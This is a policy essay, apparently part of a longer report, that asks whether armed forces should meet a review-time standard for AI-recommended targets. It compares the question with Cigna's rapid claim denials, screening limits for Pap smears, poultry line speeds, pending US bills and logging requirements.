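Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) offer a more demanding standard in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They set two conditions for the whole system, including its people and procedures:

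- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour should respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using it should understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

In the teacher's case, tracking failed because nothing in the process responded to the sale of the phone, which should have stopped the nomination. Tracing would also fail if the officer did not know how the software made mistakes and the commander had never asked. If the commander understood the error rate and set the quota anyway, responsibility could be traced to the commander.

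Critics can fairly object that the tracking and tracing conditions are vague. They set no threshold for how well a system must respond to reasons, and a designer who never saw the target may satisfy the tracing condition. They are also conditions for control, not rules of liability. Review times can test them only indirectly. A log in which reviewers regularly found errors and stopped strikes would be some evidence of tracking, while thousands of 20-second approvals with no rejections would be evidence against it.

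### The 1.2-second reviews at Cigna

Lawyers have already used review time as evidence in a dispute over health insurance. In March 2023, ProPublica and the news service The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Software called PxDx compared each treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

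Cigna (2023) disputes this account, describing PxDx as simple code-matching software, not AI or an algorithm. It said the review doesn't deny anyone care because it takes place after treatment. Cigna also says it automatically pays 94% of the claims subject to this review. These points are relevant to how much harm the denials caused, but they don't show that a doctor considered the claims Cigna refused.

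Evidence from another part of the company shows that records can reveal a pace set by managers. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) draws on spreadsheets the reporters obtained, which listed a "handle time" of four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. Cigna called this an average, but Debby Day, a former medical director there, said it was treated as a maximum. The reporters multiplied each doctor's cases by the handle times and divided by the hours worked. The results matched the productivity scores of 87% of the doctors listed.

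Cigna had put Day on an improvement plan that required a score of at least 70%, and warned that she could lose her job. For four-minute cases, that score required 84 decisions in eight hours, or just under six minutes each. Day said she needed longer because the files contained errors, including one that listed a mother as the patient instead of her baby. Cigna called Day disgruntled, said it mainly used the spreadsheet to plan staffing, and denied linking doctors' pay to their handle times. If an army kept similar records, investigators could use them to show that a commander knew the pace and enforced it.

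Patients sued over PxDx in July 2023. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* allowed part of the case to continue. California law lets only a licensed physician or another competent health professional deny a request on grounds of medical necessity. Cigna argued that its doctors did make the decisions, but Judge Dale Drozd answered that doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm. The insurance plans also promised a decision by a medical director. Cigna read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and the judge rejected that reading.

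At that stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the 1.2-second figure was accurate. The judge also dismissed every plaintiff's claim for unpaid benefits, because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six plaintiffs also lost their claims about PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had sworn that the company sent a separate letter after every PxDx denial and that there were no such letters for these three. They offered no evidence against this. The teacher's relatives could face the same difficulty, since an average of 20 seconds would not prove how long anyone had spent on him.

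Cigna (2025) denied the allegations in its formal answer that May. Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch. Both still have a claim that Cigna breached its duties as an administrator of their plans. Judge Drozd had dismissed Rentsch's claim under California law as too late, so only Dababneh now appears to have a claim under that law.

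The two sides' latest proposed schedule, in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) of 24 August, would give the plaintiffs until 29 October to ask the court to let them represent a wider class of patients, and Cigna until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. The two sides have agreed that Cigna's witnesses will give pretrial testimony only once for this case and a similar one in Connecticut, and Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. By contrast, relatives of people killed in a strike rarely get far enough in court to demand a military's records.

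## How do other fields limit the pace of human review?

The patients suing Cigna rely on rules about who must decide a claim, not on a limit on how many claims a doctor may decide in a day. But US regulators do cap the number of cervical smears one person may examine and the number of slaughtered chickens that may pass an inspector each minute.

### One hundred smears a day

A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells from the cervix on a glass slide. A technician called a cytotechnologist searches the slide under a microscope for cancer or changes that could lead to it. One slide can hold tens of thousands of cells, and most slides are normal.

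In 1987 Walt Bogdanich of The Wall Street Journal reported that some high-volume laboratories overworked their screeners, paid them by the slide and missed cancers. In 1988 Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, which required the government to cap the number of slides a person could screen. Rules issued in 1992 set the cap at 100 slides in 24 hours.

The current text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Screeners must spread the 100 slides over at least eight hours, which gives each slide an average of 288 seconds. The cap covers all of a person's work, so taking a second job doesn't raise it. Anyone who screens for less than eight hours gets a proportionally lower cap:

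maximum slides = hours spent examining slides × 100 / 8

A person who spends five hours at the microscope may review at most 62 slides. Laboratories may not use this cap as a performance target, whereas Cigna scored its doctors' productivity against a set pace.

Most screeners should have a limit below 100, because a supervisor must set each person's limit according to their accuracy and reconsider it at least every six months. The supervisor judges accuracy mainly from two checks. A qualified colleague re-examines at least 10% of the cases a screener called normal, including some from high-risk patients, before the laboratory reports those results, and the supervisor confirms every slide the screener called abnormal. If a patient is found to have cancer or an advanced precancer, the laboratory re-examines any normal slides it still has from the patient's previous five years. It also compares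 such diagnoses with biopsies where it can.

Laboratories must record how many slides each person examines each day and how many hours they spend examining them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard; Cytotechnologist responsibilities* also requires screeners to document slides they examined for other employers. With these records, an inspector can detect an overloaded screener without knowing how to read a slide. Inspectors cite laboratories that lack the records or fail to reset personal limits.

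New York has been stricter, limiting screeners to 80 smears a day, or 96 if they are experienced and accurate and their director approves. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026), proposed in August, would raise the limit to 100 for everyone and drop the special approvals.

### Counting slides when a machine has looked first

The 100-slide rule predates automated screening, as Roberson (2012) pointed out in a comment to a federal advisory committee. Hologic's ThinPrep imager, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2003, picks out 22 areas of a slide, and the screener must examine the whole slide unless all 22 look normal. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, the FDA allowed 200 slides a day on this machine, including any that needed a full manual review, so the limit was the same however many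 did.

Regulators later gave each kind of review its own weight. The FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* applies this method to a newer Hologic product, in which an AI model selects images of suspicious cells and arranges them in a gallery. Reviewing the gallery counts as half a slide, examining the whole glass slide counts as one, and doing both counts as one and a half. Federal rules require laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions, which give the same weights.

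Suppose a screener spends six hours examining slides. The cap is 6 × 100 / 8 = 75 slide equivalents, and this workload would reach it exactly:

| Type of review | Slides | Weight | Slide equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gallery only | 110 | 0.5 | 55 |
| AI gallery and whole glass slide | 10 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Whole glass slide only | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 125 | | 75 |

At the cap of 125 slides, a screener has an average of 173 seconds per slide. Checking the glass slide after a doubtful gallery uses as much of the allowance as reviewing two more galleries. That is fair, because the check takes time, but it would discourage checking if managers expected everyone to reach 125, so the ban on using the cap as a target matters even more once a machine is involved.

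The glass slide also provides an independent check, because the software didn't make it. If the AI leaves an abnormal cell out of the gallery, a person can still find it under the microscope. Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), the product's instructions, tells users to view the entire gallery and to go back to the glass if they are uncertain. But a screener who sees nothing suspicious in the gallery has no particular reason to go back to the glass.

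### Does accuracy fall before screeners reach the limit?

Tarik Elsheikh and colleagues reported in 2010 that accuracy fell significantly when screeners using the ThinPrep imager examined more than 100 slides a day, although the machine's limit was 200. In 2013 the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that laboratories using automated screening average no more than 70 slides a day per screener.

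The FDA's evaluation of the AI system found no such effect, but it tested something different, comparing 12 screeners from four laboratories. The screeners' median times per case ranged from 46 to 148 seconds. Differences in speed explained only 0.3% of the variation in how many abnormal slides they caught and 18% of the variation in how many normal slides they correctly cleared. The fastest screener caught 92.3% of the abnormal slides and the slowest caught 98.0%, but the slowest also flagged more than a quarter of the normal ones. The screener who caught the smallest share of abnormal slides, 81.3%, took a median of 116 seconds, longer than most of the others.

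Twelve people are too few to rule out an effect of speed, especially since some screeners may be fast because they are skilled. The participants weren't doing the study full-time, so it couldn't show how the same person performs near the end of a 200-case day. It does show why personal limits are useful, because a supervisor who checked only speed would have worried about the 46-second screener and missed the one who overlooked nearly a fifth of the abnormal slides.

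Reviewers can also spend less time per slide and get better results if the tool is good. In the same study, teams using the AI gallery caught 81.5% of the most serious abnormalities, compared with 74.0% when they examined the glass slides by microscope. But they also wrongly flagged more slides, 5.2% compared with 2.8%. Results varied widely between laboratories, so a laboratory can't assume it will get the average. According to Hologic, the catch rate for abnormalities of any severity rose from 87.8% to 93.4% at one site and fell from 93.2% to 87.7% at another.

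*Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* (Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues, 2025) compared the AI gallery with the older imager on 1,500 routine smears. Two of the eight authors worked for Hologic. Screeners averaged 64.8 seconds a case with the AI and 133.2 with the imager. On the 87 abnormal cases, they agreed with the original diagnosis 85.1% of the time with the AI and 75.9% with the imager, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. On normal cases, agreement was significantly lower with the AI (92.0%) than with the imager (96.1%).

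At 64.8 seconds each, 200 cases would take about 3 hours 36 minutes, but the rules spread them over at least eight hours. The cap therefore stops a laboratory from using all the time the AI saves to assign more cases. Laboratories are under pressure to do so because they are short of staff. Murphy and colleagues cite a 38% fall between 2005 and 2022 in the number of screeners taking a standard proficiency test.

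### A third of a second per chicken

US law requires government inspectors to inspect every poultry carcass, and the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, sets a maximum line speed for each inspection system. Under the fastest of the older systems for young chickens, up to four inspectors each inspected 35 birds a minute, for a maximum of 140. They looked for disease and defects and told plant employees which birds to trim or discard.

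In the late 1990s, FSIS began a pilot in which plant employees sorted the carcasses. A federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that government inspectors had to examine the carcasses themselves, not just oversee employees who did. The agency then put an inspector at the end of the line, and the court accepted this in 2002. Since 2014, any plant that slaughters young chickens has been able to choose a system based on the pilot. Under that system, one inspector sees up to 140 birds a minute after employees have sorted, washed and trimmed them.

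The line can therefore run at the same speed with a quarter of the government inspection time per bird. FSIS first proposed 175 birds a minute, but it settled on 140 after public comments and let the 20 pilot plants continue at up to 175. It began offering waivers to other plants in 2018, and by 2024 plants with waivers produced a third of the country's young chicken. In February, FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026) proposed allowing 175 in all plants using the new system. The Safe Food Coalition's *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026) opposed the increase. FSIS appears not to have issued a final rule by early December, so the general limit is still 140.

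| Work | Limit per person | Average time at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Smear, by microscope | 100 in 8 hours | 288 seconds |
| Smear, AI gallery only | 200 in 8 hours | 144 seconds |
| Chicken, fastest older system | 35 a minute | 1.7 seconds |
| Chicken, system introduced in 2014 | 140 a minute | 0.43 seconds |
| Chicken, 2026 proposal | 175 a minute | 0.34 seconds |

Inspectors on a modern poultry line have less time per bird than the 1.2 seconds Cigna reportedly spent on each claim. A quick look may be enough to spot a visibly diseased bird that plant employees should have removed, but like a commander's 20-second approval, it is only as safe as the earlier work. The plant employees who do that work are employed by a company that wants the line to run fast.

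FSIS relies heavily on a study of 97 plants between July 2018 and July 2019. Salmonella and violations of food-safety rules were not significantly more common in the plants with waivers than in the slower ones. But FSIS gave waivers only to plants with good records, and several of these ran at 140 to 160 birds a minute rather than 175. Inspectors also can't see Salmonella. The results are reasonable evidence that well-run plants can keep contamination down at higher speeds, but not a good measure of how many visibly defective birds an inspector misses in a third of a second.

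In a separate study of injuries to plant workers, 40% had work-related pain, but pain was no more common in plants with faster lines. The risk of muscle and joint disorders depended more on how many pieces each worker handled per minute, and faster plants had often added staff. Line speed is therefore a poor guide to one person's workload, just as the time between strikes is a poor guide to review time.

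The proposal defines the maximum line speed by how fast an inspector can effectively inspect each carcass. FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026) says that the inspector in charge may also slow the line whenever inspectors cannot adequately inspect the birds.

### What carries over to targeting

Nominations are as easy to count as slides, so a force that logs them could calculate each reviewer's load in the same way. Limiting that load could make a big difference in some cases. For example, a 20-person cell making the 1,000 decisions an hour that the Army hoped for would average 50 per person, four times the pace the law allows for examining smears under a microscope. But a limit alone would have achieved little in Gaza, because B.'s check for a male voice could not have revealed a mistaken identity at any pace.

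The laboratories' rechecks would be more useful. Laboratories recheck some of the slides that screeners called normal, because a missed cancer is the more dangerous error. In targeting, the more dangerous error is usually a wrong approval, so a force would recheck approvals. If one in ten of 1,000 approvals was wrong and the force rechecked 100 at random, a second reviewer with good independent evidence would find about ten errors. The force could use those errors to identify which reviewers needed a lower limit, provided it did the rechecks before the strikes, as laboratories do before they report results.

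The laboratories also keep the slides, so a second person can examine what the first one saw. A military could likewise store the images and reports that were on the reviewer's screen. In poultry plants, the inspector in charge can slow the line. Giving a reviewer the same power over the target queue would be harder in a headquarters where superiors shout for more targets, as B. said they did in Gaza.

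### What doesn't carry over

A laboratory can reasonably reset its limits on the pace of review every six months, but that could be far too slow in a war, because militants can adapt to screening and cancer cells don't. A militant who learns that changing phones attracts attention may keep the same one or give it to a relative, so an error rate measured in one month may be wrong the next.

Targets also vary more in difficulty than smears do. In the FDA's study, the middle 90% of one screener's cases took between 41 and 644 seconds, a sixteenfold range. The Washington Post reported that vetting a target in Gaza took between three minutes and five hours, a hundredfold range. An average of 288 seconds works fairly well for smears because most are normal and the mix changes little from day to day, but a target list could consist almost entirely of hard cases. Some targets also can't wait, whereas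 a laboratory can leave a slide until the next day and a plant can slow its line.

Secrecy also makes a military's records less useful. A government inspector can walk into a laboratory, compare the slide counts with the hours worked and ask for the slides. Most people who might want to check a military's records lack the clearance to see them, and the military decides who gets it.

The biggest difference from target review is that laboratories often learn whether the screener was right. A biopsy may confirm or contradict the screener, and if a patient later develops cancer, the laboratory rechecks the old slides. Usually nobody finds out whether a person was a militant after a reviewer rejects the nomination. If the reviewer approves it, the strike may destroy the evidence, and in Gaza the army reportedly stopped checking whom it had killed in strikes on junior militants. Airport managers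 avoid this problem by testing screeners with images already known to show weapons.

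## Should armed forces have to meet a review-time standard?

No armed force appears to have published a limit on how fast its staff may review targets. A legislature that wanted one could choose from at least five designs. The numbers in these examples are invented:

| Design | Example |
|---|---|
| Minimum time | Every nomination gets at least ten minutes of review |
| Maximum load | No reviewer handles more than 36 nominations in an eight-hour shift |
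| Staffing ratio | The force employs enough reviewers to give each nomination an average of ten minutes |
| Reporting duty | The force reports its review times every month, with no limit on them |
| Independent verification | Someone checks each nomination against independent evidence, however long that takes |

The first three rules are all equivalent to ten minutes per nomination. A reviewer who spends 75% of an eight-hour shift reviewing has 21,600 seconds, enough for 36 ten-minute reviews. But the rules constrain different people. A minimum time stops a reviewer from approving even an easy case quickly. A maximum load lets the reviewer save time on easy cases and spend it on hard ones. A staffing ratio obliges the reviewer's superiors to find more staff or nominate fewer targets.

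Anyone drafting a minimum would also have to decide how to count review time. If ten people may share a ten-minute minimum, each can look at the target for one minute. If one officer may review ten targets at once, the same ten minutes can count toward all ten reviews. Counting person-seconds spent on one target at a time would close the second loophole but not the first.

### What each rule would have changed

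In Gaza, a ten-minute minimum would have made B.'s check 30 times as long but no better at exposing a mistaken identity. It might not have slowed the bombing much either. If the targeting centre's 300 soldiers had spent a quarter of their time on Lavender's list, they would have had 600 hours a day, enough for 3,600 ten-minute reviews. They could have reviewed all 37,000 names in just over ten days.

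A maximum load would have done even less. B. described dozens of checks a day and could have finished 36 in 12 minutes, so a limit of 36 might hardly have mattered. The centre also seems to have had enough people to meet a staffing ratio. It lacked a requirement to find out who was using the phone, which only independent verification would have supplied. Before the war, Israel had a similar rule that analysts needed at least two independent sources, but the military relaxed its evidence requirements once the war began. A force that can suspend such a rule by itself may therefore do so when the rule matters most.

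At Minab, independent verification could have exposed the error if it had included a recent satellite image. A staffing ratio might also have helped, because Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. If a review-time rule had required ten minutes of that team's time per target, the first 1,000 targets would have needed about 167 hours. At six hours of review a day, one person would have taken 28 days and ten people less than three. The command would have had to rebuild the team, start much earlier or shorten the list.

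A minimum review time could have helped indirectly at Minab. Commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings about old intelligence for "expediency". If ten minutes had to pass before anyone could approve a target, an analyst could have used that time to look at a new image, and skipping the check would not have sped up the strike.

Air defence needs different rules, because a ten-minute minimum could get a crew killed and a maximum load makes no sense when the enemy decides how many missiles to fire. More staff would not have saved Flight 655, because the Vincennes already had enough people to read the altitude on a console. A duty to verify would have helped if it had required whatever checks were possible in the time available, and if the Patriot crew's communications had been good enough.

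A reporting duty would have worked more slowly. In Gaza, B.'s superiors already knew how the checks worked, so a report to them alone would have changed nothing, though one that reached a court or parliament might have. In Iran, the first monthly report would have come after the school strike and some 13,000 others, whereas weekly reports could have influenced most of that month's strikes. In air defence, a reporting duty would have added little, because the inquiries already had timings from recordings.

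### The five-second proposal

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the minimum for a mission if they notified Congress, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. ARI compares this notification to the notice Congress receives of covert action and cyber operations.

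The proposal covers autonomous weapons, not lists of recommended targets, so it would not apply to B.'s 20-second check. If it did, the check would easily pass. The main support for the figure is the driver study, which is a poor guide to checking someone's identity.

A statute would also have to state whether the weapon fires or keeps waiting for approval if nobody has responded when the five seconds run out, since a required delay could mean either. A distracted operator would prevent the attack if the weapon waits, but would approve it by doing nothing if the weapon fires unless somebody objects. ARI seems to intend for the weapon to wait, because it expects the rule to turn fully autonomous functions into semi-autonomous ones.

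The shootdown of Nathan White's F/A-18 is probably the best argument for a short delay. According to ARI, the Army had responded to the loss of the Tornado by keeping Patriot launchers on standby, so that firing would need a deliberate human step. The order to make them "ready" removed that safeguard. A five-second delay with a clear warning of the launch might have let the officer cancel it. But the Patriot is a time-critical defensive system, so ARI's exemption would probably have covered it.

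ARI accepts that review time is not enough without training, good displays and commanders who expect operators to question the machine. It also wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each system would come with a document listing its training data, known failures, and suitable and unsuitable uses. Such a document might have done more good at Minab than five seconds of review. Some staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, and a plain statement that it did not could have corrected them before the war.

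### The Beyer and Schiff bills

Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* reported that Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced a bill on 17 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026) sets no minimum review time, but it comes closer to independent verification. For five years, it would require a commander or operator to verify each target using "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence".

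That wording might not have saved the school at Minab. The compound had been in American databases as a military site for years, and nothing suggests that AI wrote the entry. A commander who checked Maven's recommendation against that entry could claim to have used a second source, even though the entry was the source of the mistake. B.'s check in Gaza might also have passed, because AI did not generate the man's voice. The bill would be much stronger if it required evidence the recommending system had not relied on, recent enough to show how people were using the building.

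The bill would also require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses. Because of the "or", the Pentagon could argue that general oversight is enough and that nobody has to approve each target. The bill defines autonomous weapons but not "artificial intelligence-enabled" systems, so lawyers could dispute whether it covers Maven. It also exempts any US missile defence system, which apparently includes a Patriot even when it is firing at a friendly aircraft.

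A year after the bill became law, the Pentagon would have to tell Congress how far the new rules had prevented or delayed the use of force. It would not have to report how many wrong targets the second source had exposed, so legislators might not learn what the checks had achieved.

Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), mentions review time but says only that testing of a weapon "may include" whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject recommendations. Changing "may" to "shall" would require the Pentagon to study this before it used the weapon. The bill would also require records of operators' actions, detailed enough for someone to review the engagement later.

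Schiff's bill covers weapon systems that use AI to generate, prioritise or recommend targets, though the Pentagon could still argue that a headquarters platform such as Maven is not part of a weapon system. The bill would make a senior commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements and require that commander to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control". On a day with 1,000 strikes, a commander working all 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each. In practice, the commander would have to approve classes of attack and rely on staff to check individual targets. The rule would clarify who is to blame without making anyone examine targets more carefully.

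This bill treats air defence more carefully than the Beyer bill does. It would let certain operator-supervised systems skip advance review if they defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, but not if the area they cover includes dense population or essential civilian infrastructure. Exempt systems would still have to meet its other safety requirements.

### The annual defence bill

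Axios expects any limits on military AI to be part of the National Defense Authorization Act. The Act sets defence policy and authorises most defence spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Congress has enacted one for 65 fiscal years in a row, so provisions in it are much more likely to become law than a separate bill.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version with rules on military AI. According to Just Security, these would cover autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. Commanders and operators would have to understand the context in which a system was operating and be able to supervise, intervene in or stop its use of force. The Pentagon would train them to question and override a system's output, keep a repository of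 failures, and sort systems into two tiers by how much human judgment they needed.

The House version would order a revision of Directive 3000.09 to cover AI that recommends or materially influences operational decisions, which would bring target lists under a policy written for weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change". Neither version limits the pace of review, but the Pentagon could add a limit when it revised the directive or wrote rules for the Senate's tiers. That may be better than setting the limit in a statute, because officials could change it as the software and the war changed.

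The House passed its version of the 2027 defense authorization bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to the legislative tracker Legis1. Eight days earlier, the Senate had voted 50 to 46 to move towards debate, short of the 60 votes needed. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records another motion to take up the bill on 27 July. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's version rather than one passed by the full Senate.

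The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists no compromise text. This is weak evidence that negotiations had not finished by early December, since the page may be out of date. The separate Beyer and Schiff bills do not appear to have become law either. Schiff's bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 8 June. Both will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress enacts them.

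A hearing on 16 September added to the pressure for rules. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026) lists Steven Feldstein and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch among the witnesses. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control. The commission is a House body that cannot amend bills, so its influence depends on persuading the legislators who can.

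### International talks

The main United Nations talks cover autonomous weapons, not decision-support systems. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. At a session that ended on 6 March 2026, several states wanted binding language requiring "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. The United States opposed fixed thresholds that could constrain military operations.

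The treaty's expert group said in its 2023 report that states should, when necessary, limit how long an autonomous weapon operates. That would not guarantee time for human review, because a weapon allowed to operate for only ten minutes could still give its operator one second to stop an attack. A requirement for "context-appropriate" control could be read as including enough time to decide, but it doesn't specify how much. It is unclear whether the review conference in November 2026 adopted anything more specific.

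Target lists come up in a separate UN discussion of military AI, for which Human Rights Watch prepared a briefing in June 2026. They also fall within the scope of the international REAIM summits on responsible military AI. The 2024 summit in Seoul produced a non-binding *Blueprint for Action* that calls for appropriate human involvement, including human judgment and control over the use of force, but sets no minimum review time. The United States and China did not endorse the declaration from the next summit, in Spain in February 2026.

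A binding international minimum for review time looks unlikely while the United States opposes fixed thresholds and the treaty talks require consensus. States could more easily agree to exchange information on how they test whether reviewers have enough time, because they would not have to accept the same minimum.

### Would a limit restrain commanders?

The best argument for a numerical limit is that people can check whether it was followed. The legal duty to do "everything feasible" leaves a commander to judge what was feasible, usually in secret. A reviewer whose superiors are demanding more targets could point to a limit of 36 per shift, and an inspector could later compare the number of nominations with the number of staff on duty. ARI adds that a statutory minimum would make officials justify removing the human, rather than making others justify keeping one.

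A minimum review time removes the reward for skipping a check, as it might have done at Minab. But critics can reply that an officer could open a folder, wait out the ten minutes and approve the target without studying the evidence. The officer still needs evidence to examine and a reason to look at it.

A minimum could also take time away from the cases that need it most. The earlier hypothetical team of ten reviewers had 216,000 person-seconds for 600 nominations. It approved 540 plain cases in 20 seconds each and spent 57 minutes on each of the other 60. Under a five-minute minimum, the plain cases would take 162,000 person-seconds and leave only 15 minutes for each doubtful one. If the team had sorted the cases well, complying with the rule would probably lead it to approve more wrong targets.

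A maximum of 60 nominations per reviewer would avoid this problem, because the team could divide its time as before. But it would let a careless team spend 20 seconds on every nomination and leave the rest of its review time unused. A maximum load works only if someone also checks the quality of the reviews, as laboratories do with smears.

A military minimum could become the time that superiors expect every review to take, much as Cigna, according to Debby Day, treated its average handle time as a maximum. Lawyers might also present a ten-minute review as proof that the officer had verified the target. Legislators could reduce both risks by banning the use of the minimum as a productivity goal and by stating that meeting it does not prove compliance with the law of war.

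Reviewers can also formally satisfy a duty to verify without obtaining independent evidence. Colonel Klein's staff telephoned the same informant repeatedly before the Kunduz bombing, and a careless reviewer might count each call as a separate source. An analyst could also cite an intelligence report and a summary of that report as though they were independent. A useful rule would require reviewers to record the original source and collection time of each piece of evidence.

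### What would a limit cost in a fast war?

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators, "We absolutely have to stay ahead," and named targeting cycles among the areas where AI gives an advantage (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). Retired general David Deptula told Air & Space Forces Magazine that targeting methods designed for fighting insurgents would probably not suit a war with China, which would differ in pace and scale. An enemy that ignored review limits might find and destroy its targets first.

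This objection is strong for targets that move or are about to attack. If a missile launcher stays in the open for 15 minutes, a 10-minute minimum review uses up two-thirds of the time available to hit it. The delay might let the launcher escape or fire on a town, in which case the rule would have led to deaths.

It is much weaker for buildings that planners have known about for years. Just Security cites a Pentagon official's sworn statement that Maven helped US forces hit 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. Giving each target the 3,320 person-seconds of review that the ammunition depot received would have taken about 1,844 person-hours. If reviewers worked 12 hours a day and spent 75% of that time reviewing, 52 people could have done it in those four days. Fewer people could have done it if they had started before the war. Careful review at this pace would need more staff, but it would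 not have to slow the campaign.

Fast review also hurts a force militarily when it lets wrong targets through. If one nomination in ten is wrong and reviewers catch none of the errors, a force that strikes 1,000 targets wastes weapons on 100 of them. Planners who want to defeat China therefore have a military reason to catch those errors, particularly if missiles are scarce. Armed forces also already accept limits on attacking civilians, even when the enemy ignores those limits.

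Any workable rule would still need exceptions for urgent cases. These should depend on the danger of waiting, not on the type of weapon, because a Patriot battery isn't always facing a missile and a drone crew sometimes sees an attack about to happen. But commanders can be wrong about urgency, as the team that killed Zemari Ahmadi in Kabul was when it believed an attack was imminent. A force should therefore have to record the reason for each exception and report the total. If a command claimed urgency for 900 of 1,000 target nominations, legislators would know the rule was not working.

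A rule that covered only recommended targets might also lead commanders to switch to autonomous weapons, which do not need a reviewer for each target. ARI's proposal would leave the opposite gap, since a force could avoid it by sending machine-generated targets to a person who approved each one in a second. Legislators should cover both recommended targets and autonomous weapons, even if the requirements differ.

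### A standard based on the check

The evidence supports requiring a standard, but not the same number of seconds for every target. For planned attacks on buildings and people, the most useful requirement would be independent verification with recent evidence. Legislators could allow an exception where such evidence was unavailable and waiting would endanger people. The requirement would go beyond what the law of war clearly requires, and it would prevent some lawful attacks on targets that only one source could identify. Losing those attacks seems acceptable when the target will still be there tomorrow and the alternative is to rely on software with a known error rate.

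For air defence, rules about displays, warnings and communication would help more than a minimum review time. A short delay before an automatic launch might be worth having when a battery is not under heavy attack, as in the F/A-18 case, but the military would have to test whether the delay left enough time to stop a real missile.

Time would come in through staffing. A force would first measure how long its reviewers need to carry out the required check properly, and then calculate how many it needs:

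reviewers = (nominations per hour × seconds per check) / (3,600 × share of time spent reviewing)

If a proper check takes one person ten minutes and reviewers spend 75% of their time reviewing, 100 nominations an hour require 23 reviewers on duty. If new software doubles the nominations to 200 an hour, the force needs 45. A commander who cannot find 22 more reviewers would have to send fewer nominations for review.

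## How could review times be verified?

A limit on the pace of review, or a duty to check independent evidence, restrains commanders only if someone can find out whether reviewers complied. The targeting software can log most of what an inspector needs. But the force being inspected usually runs that software, so the inspector also has to compare the log with staffing records and test the reviewers.

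### What should a log record?

| Entry | What an inspector could learn from it |
|---|---|
| When the reviewer opened the nomination and when they decided | Review time, and whether the reviewer had several nominations open at once |
| Which images and reports the reviewer opened, with their sources and dates | Whether the reviewer saw recent evidence that the recommending system had not relied on |
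| The decision and the reason for it | Whether the evidence supports the reason, and whether reviewers paste the same reason into every approval |
| The reviewer's identity, authority and shift | Workload, and whether the reviewer was on duty and allowed to approve the target |

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for networks of AI agents, has a similar list for human approvals. The list includes the information "presented" to the approver. A targeting log should also record which items the officer opened, because a screen can present ten images to an officer who opens only one. The design also requires a rule for what happens when no approver is available, and a targeting log should record each use of that rule.

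*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out that a log can be perfectly preserved and still not establish the fact a court needs. This is why the reviewer's reason for approving a target matters. An entry reading "approved, 14:02:20" proves that someone approved the target, but not that they verified it was military. If the entry also gives a reason, such as "Tuesday's satellite image shows launchers in the yard", an inspector can look at the image.

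The military AI bills in the US Senate call for audit logs and targeting records, but Just Security found that they give little guidance on what a force must keep to reconstruct a decision. The Pentagon's procedure for buying software also has no fixed way to verify, before a targeting program leaves the planning phase, that people will be able to oversee the system meaningfully, according to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026). The planning phase would be the easiest time to require a log of what reviewers open, because the supplier has not yet designed the screen.

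### How do hashes protect a log?

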